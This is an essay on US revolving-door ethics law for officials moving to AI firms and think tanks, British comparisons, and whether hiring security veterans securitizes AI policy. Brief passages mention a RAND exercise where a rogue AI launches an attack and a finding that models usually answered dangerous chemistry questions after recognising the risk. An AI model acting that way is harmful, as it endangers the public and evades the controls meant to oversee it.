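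Procurement law is one of the few areas where Congress has barred former officials from taking a job at all. An official who played a leading part in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year, unless it comes from a part of the company that makes different products. AI companies now sell to the Pentagon, so this rule may cover the officers who buy their models.

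Lawyers have a further duty to keep out of matters they handled in government. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* notes that Washington's professional conduct rules mirror the federal restrictions and in effect require law firms to screen former government lawyers from some of their work. The duty extends to advising on a case behind the scenes, which an engineer who worked on the same case could do.

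Presidents have sometimes set stricter limits than the statutes do by making appointees sign an ethics pledge. President Biden's pledge doubled the one-year cooling-off period and restricted some behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. President Trump revoked the order requiring that pledge on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and had not replaced it by the end of that year.

### Stricter limits for defence and intelligence

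Section 1045 of the fiscal 2018 defence act also restricts generals, admirals and senior Pentagon civilians. It bars officers with three or more stars from lobbying about defence for two years after retirement, and those with one or two stars for one year. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Strict New DOD Revolving Door Prohibitions Effective Now* (2018) that this goes much further than section 207. A retired Air Force general who could previously have called the Navy may not lobby senior officials anywhere in the Pentagon, or those in other departments about defence matters. The law also covers research and planning that support someone else's lobbying.

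The Pentagon has interpreted the ban on behind-the-scenes help narrowly. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, report that the department applies it only to lobbying of other agencies. Oddly, this means a recently retired general may help an AI company prepare a pitch to the Pentagon, where he has contacts, but not a pitch about the same defence programme to the White House budget office.

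Section 1045 also contains no penalties, as Wiley Rein points out, and it permits a good deal. POGO, a watchdog group that generally wants tougher rules, notes in *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain Pentagon Swamp* that former officials can still submit written comments and some public petitions, among other things. The Department of Defense issued its rules for applying the law, *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), more than two years after the law took effect.

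Former intelligence staff face stricter limits when they work for foreign governments. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees* permanently bans people who held certain sensitive posts from working for a short list of governments, such as China's and Russia's. For other foreign governments, *ICD 712*, the directive that applies the law, sets a 30-month ban. An agency head can waive either ban if doing so would not harm national security. Under the Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*, people who take such jobs must report them on acceptance and then at least once a year. Retired military officers need permission from both their service and the State Department before they take a job with any foreign government.

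Many of these people also signed secrecy agreements that require them to show their writing to the government before they publish it. For intelligence officers, this duty lasts for life. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government could take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. If a former CIA analyst joins a think tank to write about Chinese AI, the review may delay an article until the model it describes is out of date. An employer could reduce the problem by giving the analyst work that isn't for publication, or by adding a co-author with no clearance who writes about other parts of the subject.

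### Three job offers for a Commerce official

Suppose an official runs chip licensing at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. She helped write the rules on AI chips and worked on the June 2026 letter that restricted two of Anthropic's models. Her staff also handled a chip maker's licence application that she never saw. She is a career official paid above the senior threshold, and she leaves on 1 January 2027 with offers from a think tank, Anthropic and a foreign government's AI institute.

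| New employer | Not allowed in 2027 | Not allowed for longer | Allowed from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Asking her old bureau to act | Representing it on the Anthropic letter (permanently) or the chip maker's application (until 2029) | Publishing, lobbying Congress, advising colleagues |
| Anthropic | Asking her old bureau to act | The same | Preparing the company's case, meeting Congress and most other agencies |
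| Foreign institute | Asking her old bureau to act, or helping the institute to influence any US decision | The same | Testing models, training staff |

**At the think tank**, she can publish a criticism of the chip rules in her first week, since an article addressed to the public isn't a request to the bureau. But for a year she may not sign the think tank's formal comment on a proposed rule. A colleague may sign a comment she helped write, provided she doesn't arrange for the bureau to learn of her involvement. She may also give the bureau a statement based on her own special knowledge if nobody pays her for it, but that could be hard to show if the think tank pays her to analyse chip rules.

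A former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security who joins Anthropic's policy team must avoid contact with the bureau for a year, but not with the whole Commerce Department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency Components for Purposes of 18 U.S.C. 207(c)* treats the bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as separate agencies, although both belong to Commerce. The institute houses the government's centre for testing AI models, so she could meet the testers about a new model during that year. If she had been the undersecretary in charge of the bureau, she would have to stay away from the whole department, because Congress sets that position's pay on a special schedule.

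The permanent ban could cause her more trouble. A dispute about whether Anthropic had kept the promises it made when Commerce lifted the June controls would probably be part of the same matter, in which case she could never argue the company's side of it to the government. A restriction on a later model might be a new matter, depending on how far the facts, people and issues overlapped. She would be wise to get written advice from Commerce's ethics office before calling anyone.

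In private, the former official could do almost anything short of revealing secrets. She could explain which arguments the bureau finds persuasive, draft a licence application, and prepare a colleague for a meeting with her former deputy. An AI company might well value this help more than the meeting itself.

**The foreign institute.** She could help a foreign institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, design tests or recruit engineers. But she could not advise it during 2027 on how to persuade the US government to let British testers use a restricted American model, even if she never spoke to an American official. This is the one common case in which section 207 restricts private advice. The restriction depends on whether she intended to influence a US decision, which would be hard to judge in practice because a good test result might be what the institute wanted to show US officials.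 If she had come from a covered intelligence post, she would probably have needed a waiver to take the job before the middle of 2029.

### Officials who have moved to AI companies

Paul Nakasone retired as head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. As a four-star general, he was subject to section 1045's two-year limit. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, within that period. The law would have barred Nakasone from asking the Pentagon for the contract, but he could have told OpenAI's staff what the Pentagon was likely to want. He could also help the company with the task his career had best prepared him for, protecting its model weights from foreign spies.

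Three Biden administration officials took roles at Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined in 2025 to lead work on uses of AI that benefit the public. Her institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 to test its models. If she worked on that agreement herself, section 207 would permanently bar her from representing the company to the government on it. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, now leads Anthropic's national security policy. Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, advises the company and teaches at Johns Hopkins University. A former senior White House official can't avoid the cooling-off year by contacting a different White House office, because the statute forbids treating offices within the president's executive office as separate agencies.

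Anthropic seems more likely to have hired these former officials because they understood how the government approaches AI than to gain political access, the motive often attributed to it. Officials who leave with a defeated party have few contacts in the next administration, and about a year after these moves the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. However, their contacts in Congress and among career officials would have survived the election.

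Former officials can also influence an AI company without joining its staff. In 2025, Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, became a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He had left his government jobs long before, so the cooling-off periods didn't affect his appointment. But it does raise the question of whether the head of a think tank that advises the government on AI should also help govern an AI company. Post-employment law doesn't address this because it covers only the relationship between a former official and the government, so the think tank's readers depend on it to disclose the role.

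### How Britain handles the same moves

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, a minister must ask for advice before accepting a new post within two years of leaving office, and the advice usually comes with conditions. The most senior civil servants must do much the same. The adviser can fit the conditions to the job, whereas American officials get one set of rules for everyone and have to work out how it applies to them.

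Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, about 15 months after he left office. He said he would give the money to charity. The advisory committee on business appointments told him not to lobby the British government on the companies' behalf for two years after he left office, and not to advise them on bids for its contracts. The lobbying ban covers every department, so Sunak had less freedom to lobby than a senior American official has. The condition on contracts also limits private advice, which section 207 seldom does.

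But the committee couldn't punish anyone who ignored it, and governments of both parties had long heard complaints about this. The Labour government closed the committee in the same month that the committee published its advice to Sunak. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles senior civil servants and political advisers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may have to give back their severance payment. This penalty is small compared with what an AI company can pay, and much milder than an American prison sentence.

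George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with governments on national AI projects. He had left office in 2016, so the rules no longer applied. His contacts from government were nine years old by then, which suggests that a company may value general standing and the ability to talk to finance ministers long after any reasonable cooling-off period ends.

### What studies of the revolving door have found

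Critics of these moves mainly worry that former officials may sell access to friends still in government, and that officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it before leaving. Nobody seems to have tested either worry on AI policy, but economists have studied both elsewhere.

The best-known evidence on access comes from lobbyists who used to work for US senators. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, published in 2012, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that such a lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyist still knew as much about policy, so the drop is a good measure of what clients had paid for the connection to that senator. Most of the revenue remained. Some of it will have come from knowledge and skill and some from other connections, but the study's method can't fully separate the two.

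The evidence on whether officials are lenient toward future employers is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Export licensing is fairly similar, because officials decide many individual applications from companies that might later hire them. But Ed deHaan and three colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later left for private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively. A tough record in court impresses law firms that need good litigators. An AI company that wants someone who can find the weak points in a safety case might likewise prefer an official who had been tough on the industry.

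The rules also have drawbacks, which are easier to see in promotions than in resignations. Under section 207, officials whose pay reaches a set threshold are barred from contacting their former agency for one year after they leave. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that federal salaries cluster just below that threshold. They estimated that in agencies with broad regulatory powers, 32% of regulators responded to the incentive to stay under it, giving up about 5% of their potential pay.

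The most thorough study on defence, which Congress required, is by Levine and colleagues. They compared personnel records from before and after changes in the rules and found no consistent sign that stricter limits made senior officers or civilians leave sooner. They couldn't tell from the records whether weaker officers had replaced the best ones. In interviews, they heard weak evidence that some generals retire with two stars to avoid the longer ban that comes with a third, and stronger evidence that the rules deterred civilians whom the Pentagon wanted for senior, temporary and specialised jobs.

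Outsiders have reason to mind the rules more than career officials do. A general with thirty years of service has a pension and a strong attachment to the institution, while an AI engineer considering a two-year appointment has to think about the job after it. If the engineer accepts, conflict-of-interest rules may still keep them from working on matters involving the company they know best.

Levine and colleagues also traced where former senior defence officials worked, using Pentagon data, LinkedIn profiles and lobbying records:

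| Employer | Share of former senior officials |
|---|---|
| Ten largest defence contractors | About 2% |
| Hundred largest defence contractors | About a quarter |
| Nonprofits, associations, think tanks and universities | About a third |
| Other employers, including small consultancies | About two thirds |

These shares add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap, perhaps because some people hold several jobs. Well under 1% were registered lobbyists for the hundred largest contractors. This is only partly reassuring, because a consultant who tells a client whom to call and what to say may never have to register. About a third of the officials had chosen to work for nonprofits, the same kind of employer as AI governance organisations, which suggests that these organisations have many potential recruits.

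Many of those interviewed had worked for or with the companies whose access was in question, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which carried out the study, depends on Pentagon contracts, so their account of how useful former officials are to industry deserves some scepticism. It is most convincing about companies new to defence. An established contractor can sell to the Pentagon without help, but a start-up may not know which office to approach or what a military requirement means, and a former officer can explain each side to the other. An AI safety nonprofit that wants to tell the Pentagon about a dangerous flaw has the same difficulty.

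### Proposals to loosen or tighten the rules

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to weaken section 1045. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*, the proposal would narrow the two-year ban to the part of the department where someone had worked and remove the limit on behind-the-scenes help. A similar request in 2020 failed. This time the Pentagon argued that the existing rules could cut it off from its former officials' expertise and have an "adverse effect" on recruitment and retention.

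The wording closely follows a passage in the study by Levine and colleagues, and the proposal resembles one of the options they described. But the study supports only part of the argument. Its interviews suggest an effect on recruiting civilians, while its statistical analysis found no effect on retention. The Pentagon would have a better case for a narrower exception covering technical specialists, since the evidence indicates that it is losing them.

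Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute called the Pentagon's reasoning a "cop-out". He pointed out that people already avoid cooling-off periods by working as consultants behind the scenes. Public Citizen, a campaign group, wants Congress to ban more of this work, including strategic consulting. Levine and colleagues answer that a ban on private advice has little to do with improper influence, because the danger is that former officials will lean on old colleagues, and private advice involves no contact with them.

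Freeman is right that private advice can exploit connections. If a former general tells a company which colonel is wavering and what worries him, the company gets much of the benefit it would get if the general called the colonel himself. Yet a complete ban would also stop a retired officer from telling an AI safety group why its proposal can't work on a submarine. A better rule would forbid private advice on particular contracts and licences that the official had handled, and allow general advice. Lawyers already work under a similar rule, though Congress would still have to find a way to enforce it on everyone else.

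Some members of Congress have wanted longer bans. In 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, proposed by Mills, a Florida Republican, would have extended the period during which senior defence leaders may not try to influence the government. It would have amended section 207, which, unlike section 1045, carries criminal penalties.

Neither proposal would cover the officials with the most power over AI companies. Levine and colleagues observe that regulators outside the Pentagon make decisions worth as much to industry as a large weapons contract, but have lighter post-employment rules. A Commerce official who decides whether a chip maker may sell to China can affect billions of dollars of revenue. For her first year after leaving, her lobbying ban covers only one bureau, while a retired general who never handled a contract may not lobby any part of the Pentagon. If Congress wants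 to protect AI policy from industry capture, it should probably begin with the rules for Commerce officials.

### Whether nonprofits should have milder limits

Section 207 applies in mostly the same way to nonprofit and for-profit employers. A former official who joins a nonprofit think tank has the same cooling-off period as one who joins OpenAI. The main exception is for universities. An employee of an accredited, degree-granting institution may contact their old agency on its behalf immediately, though the bans on particular matters and foreign governments still apply. A similar exception covers state governments.

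The distinction produces strange results in AI policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is part of Georgetown University, so a former export-control official could join it and, in her first week, ask her old bureau for a rule change on the university's behalf. If she took the same job at the Center for a New American Security, she would have to wait a year. Both centres publish similar research and compete for many of the same people. Recruiters at independent think tanks could reasonably arrange a joint post with a university, but the exception covers only what the person does as the university's employee.

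The argument for milder limits is that a think tank can't profit from a favourable rule, and that a year without contact is a long time if AI timelines are short. The second point is much weaker if timelines are long.

The argument against exempting nonprofits from these restrictions is that donors could use them to get around the rules. Some of the largest donors to AI policy work have had stakes in AI companies, and a company that could not send its own former official to the Commerce Department might pay a friendly nonprofit to send one. Advocates who sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe can also press their old colleagues as hard as any lobbyist, and may be more confident that they're right.

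Congress could extend the university exception to independent research nonprofits, provided the nonprofits name their main donors and publish what their former officials send to their old agencies. An arms-control veteran could then explain a verification problem to the people who have to solve it, and a rival could read the explanation and object. The same condition would improve the existing exception for universities, since professors can also have corporate sponsors.

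## Whether recruiting security veterans turns AI governance into a security matter

A field that hires many people from armies and intelligence agencies might come to see AI mainly in terms of rivals, secrets and emergencies, even where a product regulator or a treaty would work better. Post-employment law, which limits whom former officials may contact, doesn't address this risk. To judge whether this has happened, we need to know what it means to turn an issue into a security matter, and who did that to AI.

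### What securitization means

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The process starts when a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something's survival is at stake. The threatened object is often a state, but it could be an economy, a culture or a species. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can use measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force.

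Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify mass surveillance and war. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares calling something a security issue, or securitizing it, to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words is itself an act, by which an official claims special powers to respond. Securitization theory can't settle whether a threat is real. A government can securitize something harmless or neglect something deadly, so evidence that someone has securitized AI doesn't establish that they were wrong to do so.

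*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes between speakers who describe a threat and those who describe a risk. A threat involves a named enemy and a need for urgent action, while a risk involves conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions such as safety margins. The researchers coded 25 American texts by theme. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), 10.7% of the codes concerned militarization and 3.3% regulation, and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% of the codes concerned militarization and 20.3% regulation.

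This fits the idea that security professionals talk about threats, but Congress had told the commission to study national security, so the commission would probably have written about rivals whoever had staffed it. The comparison also shows that the commission's vocabulary didn't automatically spread to the next administration. Word counts can also miss exceptional measures. Biden's order required developers to report on large training runs, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider ordinary politics, since drug and aircraft makers do much the same. But the legal basis for the requirement was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

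### How recruits could change the field

An experienced recruit from the security world could affect each part of the process:

| Part of the process | What the recruit brings | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Rank, and a vocabulary of threats | Officials believe warnings they used to ignore |
| Threatened object | A career spent protecting one country | Staff write about national advantage instead of humanity |
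| Audience | Contacts in defence departments and on intelligence committees | Generals get briefings before consumer groups do |
| Exceptional measures | Long experience of classified work | Secret tests seem normal |

Hiring security veterans can shift AI governance toward security even if nobody intends it. If a think tank hires three China analysts, it will probably write more about China, get more meetings with people who worry about China, and show donors that those people read its work. The donors then fund more of it. Analysts are also trained to ask who the adversary is, which is useful when model weights are stolen but not when a hospital's diagnostic tool is unreliable.

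The Frontier Security Institute illustrates such a change, with the United States replacing humanity as the threatened object. According to the institute's *The Team*, the Center for AI Safety funds it. The center's 2023 statement on extinction risk was about a threat to humanity. The institute concentrates on institutions that will "field, govern, and compete with those systems", and when it announced its fellows, it promised to help the government "strengthen its position against adversaries". Its executive director commanded a Navy destroyer and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

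These are promotional texts for readers in the Pentagon and Congress. The same announcement also lists protecting frontier AI from theft and sabotage, which people worried about extinction want too, and the center still does its own research. So the statements are good evidence of how the institute wants to sound but weak evidence of what its staff believe. The institute's reports will be more informative, especially if they ever recommend something that would slow American AI development.

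### The renamed institutes

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The word "safety" covers harm in general, as in aviation safety, while "security" usually implies an attacker.

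Security officials were involved with the institute long before it changed its name in February 2025. When ministers set up its predecessor in 2023, they appointed the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser to its advisory board. Before the name change, the institute was also already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. These officials may have helped to steer it towards such dangers, but their presence since 2023 can't explain why the name changed when it did.

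Politics explains the date better. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025) interprets his speeches that year as a turn from global governance towards a more nationalistic approach. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had an obvious reason to stop saying "safety". Companies had an influence too. PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* argues that British policymakers relied on the industry's own story about AI, and that their contacts in Silicon Valley strengthened the shift towards treating AI and cybersecurity as one subject.

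The American case fits the theory less well. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had come from finance, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped "safety" without adding "security", and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation and censorship, but he told the center to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By October 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Ministers seem to choose the names to suit their own tastes, and recruits had little visible part in either country's choice.

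### The June 2026 order and memorandum

The events of June 2026 are a better test because they shifted authority. In early May, CAISI's role was growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Defense One (2026) reported that officials were also debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee testing, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already testing Mythos.

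The intelligence agencies won most of that argument. Under the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. Three days later, President Trump sent the national security memorandum NSPM-11 to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary. It endorses several more tasks for the NSA, including helping companies protect their models from theft. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called the order a notable shift that gave the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles.

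Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about these reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

In the theory's terms, the main speakers were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials who warned about Mythos, and the threatened objects were banks and other critical infrastructure. The audience included the president, the companies and Congress, and part of it was already convinced. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on intelligence matters, told a conference in May that "it would be insane" to deny the NSA the best hacking tools.

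But the measures were only partly exceptional. The order makes cooperation voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, and the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, according to PBS. The exceptional part was the secrecy, because a classified threshold means the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out. The most exceptional measure of the month, the letter that restricted two of Anthropic's models, came from the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so moving AI policy from intelligence agencies to civilian ones wouldn't by itself bring back ordinary politics.

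### Did recruits cause it?

There is little sign that recruited security veterans drove the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for the order's voluntary approach, according to Horizon. Wiles had run election campaigns, Bessent had run a hedge fund, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had run a foreign aid agency. None of them entered AI policy through a fellowship for security veterans. Career security staff don't seem to have driven the order either, since the National Security Council's cyber staff reportedly were not central to it.

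Other explanations account for more. Mythos was good at hacking, and the NSA has some of the government's best hackers. If the first alarming model had been good at designing viruses, officials might have turned to health agencies or the national laboratories. Staffing also mattered. The NSA had largely avoided the steep cuts at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, though it had lost its leaders in a political purge the year before, according to the Brennan Center. A president who wants a test designed in 60 days will tend to choose an agency with enough staff to do it.

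The memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced is even stronger evidence that security professionals do not always put security agencies in charge. President Biden signed it in October 2024, and his National Security Council staff coordinated it. It made the civilian AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, and gave the NSA the narrower job of classified tests for hacking.

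The timing also suggests that recruits mostly followed the shift toward security or were responding to Mythos, as officials were. Horizon launched its Rapid Response Fellowship in response to the June directives, and the Frontier Security Institute named its fellows in July.

The claim that recruiting security veterans turns AI governance into a security matter is more convincing for earlier years. RAND and other security-minded think tanks probably helped make chips and training runs a national security concern. But RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on extinction risk before he worked in intelligence. He took the issue from the AI risk field to the security establishment, which is roughly the reverse of what critics of recruitment fear.

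Recruits could still make the change harder to undo. Only people with security clearances can examine a classified test, so a nonprofit that wants to know whether the NSA's threshold makes sense will look for former NSA staff. Officials will consult those same people about the next threshold. As secrecy brings more veterans into the field, the field will have less reason to object to secrecy.

The civilian side has survived so far. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, launched a platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not release it or say how it would test models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the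 agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The case against security framing

"Power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to take control of an issue, Wæver warned. Calling something a security problem gives the state an important role in dealing with it, which he wrote "is not always an improvement".

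One is that governments will race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on a 2023 thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied past attempts to get great powers to treat a danger to all humanity as a common threat. He concluded that these attempts failed mainly because rival leaders feared each other and put national power ahead of everyone's survival. A government that thinks this way will see a company that pauses to fix a dangerous model as losing ground to China. Some security professionals read NSPM-11 in similar terms. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

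Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the race also lowers safety standards. They blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for using an alleged arms race and speculative extinction risks to justify looser limits than engineers accept for other dangerous systems. A Pentagon safety standard, for example, calls for engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. Military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so an exception for AI weapons could spread to hospitals and power stations. This is a serious criticism of recruits who bring only urgency, and a good reason to hire veteran engineers who have spent years refusing to certify unsafe weapons.

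Secrecy keeps the public out of AI governance. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that security agencies can classify information, restrict who takes part and control how everyone else understands the issue. Independent researchers can't find mistakes in a test they aren't allowed to see, and voters can't judge whether the NSA has set its threshold too high, or so low that it gets early access to models that pose no threat.

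A security agenda can also crowd out attention to ordinary harms. Tech Policy Press objects that the June order does nothing about the mass collection of personal data to train models, or about what an intelligence agency might learn from early access to them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. An order about hacking doesn't have to cover privacy, but senior officials have limited time, and fewer people in government are now responsible for these harms.

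Other countries also lose their say. The order gives the State Department no task, and the memorandum gives it only one, planning how to work with allies against foreign AI threats. Neither document includes a task concerning talks with China. A habit of thinking about adversaries could do the most damage here, because the players in RAND's exercises wanted Beijing's help as soon as they learned that a rogue AI had launched the attack. The vocabulary may be less of an obstacle than the lack of talks. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so Chinese officials might not notice the change from "safety" to "security" in the name of Britain's institute.

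### The case for it

Defenders can reply that a measure taken for selfish reasons may protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US government that, out of rivalry, makes AI companies guard their model weights from China. The same protections keep out terrorists and may slow the spread of dangerous models. They think the effect of security framing depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which danger it names and how it responds. Other countries benefit from its precautions if it fears the technology, but probably not if it mainly fears losing to a rival.

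Their historical precedent is biological weapons. The United States ended its own programme in 1969, partly so that other states would be less likely to acquire such weapons, and an international ban followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme anyway, based on the same national security reasoning that had led governments to agree to the treaty.

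Authority, money and speed are easier to defend. The order allowed 60 days for the voluntary framework, which the White House announced on the first working day after the deadline. Congress has debated AI legislation for years without passing anything comparable. Security agencies also have computers that can hold classified material, staff who know how foreign spies break into companies, and long experience planning for unprecedented disasters.

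Security documents can include what AI safety researchers ask for. NSPM-11 requires the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders agencies to prioritise research on these properties. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* observes that safety-minded companies and security agencies now have overlapping aims, though they describe them differently. An AI policy advocacy group also welcomed the memorandum (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). But the memorandum also requires that no "commercial entity or adversary" be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, so a company that wanted to switch off a model it had found to be dangerous might have to ask the Pentagon first.

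Arms control is probably the best argument for recruiting security veterans, though not for treating AI as a security matter. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Paul Nitze, who had drafted the 1950 policy paper calling for a huge American military build-up, spent much of the 1980s negotiating limits on missiles. Such people knew what their own side could safely give up, and hawks found it hard to call them naive. But scientists and mass protests also pushed governments towards several of these agreements, and other security professionals had built the weapons. The record therefore shows that veterans can negotiate restraint when leaders want it, but not that treating AI as a security matter makes leaders want it.

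Some theorists argue that a sufficiently dire problem, such as climate change, ought to be securitized because nothing else will mobilise enough resources. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead want governments to manage AI risks through ordinary regulation as far as possible, though they concede that this is difficult when great powers are competing.

The disagreement is over whether ordinary politics is fast enough, and the answer seems to depend on the danger. Theft of model weights and AI-assisted hacking involve attackers, and security agencies have relevant skills and a reason to keep some details secret. Bias, fraud and unsafe products look more like the problems that consumer and aviation regulators already handle in public. Loss of control is harder to classify because it could be urgent enough to justify emergency powers, but it may begin inside an American company, where looking for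 a foreign enemy won't help. Preventing it may also require cooperation with the country that the security establishment most distrusts.

### Safeguards

Organisations that hire veterans could put them in teams with engineers, civil liberties lawyers and people who work on consumer harms. The Federation of American Scientists did something similar in its meetings on AI and biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and the military. Its report keeps the standard security formula for risk, but advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats people or AI systems as the relevant actor, and what evidence would change their minds. These questions sensibly correct a habit of looking for human enemies. But this is only one report, and nobody seems to have compared the recommendations of mixed teams with those of all-veteran teams. Researchers could start by coding publications from before and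 after think tanks hired security staff, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded government texts.

Civilian leadership has a mixed record. Civilians ran the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1947, yet it kept most of its work secret and helped build a stockpile of about 31,000 warheads within two decades. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is a more recent cautionary example. Civilian leaders are likely to help more if they have to explain their decisions to a court or legislature.

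Publication has somewhat better support. The White House could reportedly silence CAISI with an instruction, but it couldn't have silenced a university or a nonprofit that way, so outside work is a useful backup. Publishing also gives people grounds to object if it stops, and Senator Budd could object to the missing reports because CAISI had been publishing them. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that nobody should accept consequential AI outputs on "institutional faith" alone, a principle that could apply equally to a secret government test.

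Evaluators can publish test results without revealing the questions. Scale AI worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends, and gave them to about 30 frontier models. Scale kept the data private so that developers couldn't train their models on it, but released the overall findings. One finding, FedScoop reported, was that models usually answered a question even after recognising that it could be dangerous. The NSA could likewise announce how many models it had tested and how many had crossed its threshold.

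Recruiting diplomats alongside defence staff would be the most direct way to take other countries into account. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy already recruits from diplomacy and aid, but none of the 14 biographies that the Frontier Security Institute published mentions a diplomatic career. There is no direct evidence that diplomats change what such organisations recommend, and a diplomat at a nonprofit can't give the State Department a larger role. But a former diplomat can at least ask how the Chinese government will interpret a report before it is published, and may have contacts there to consult.
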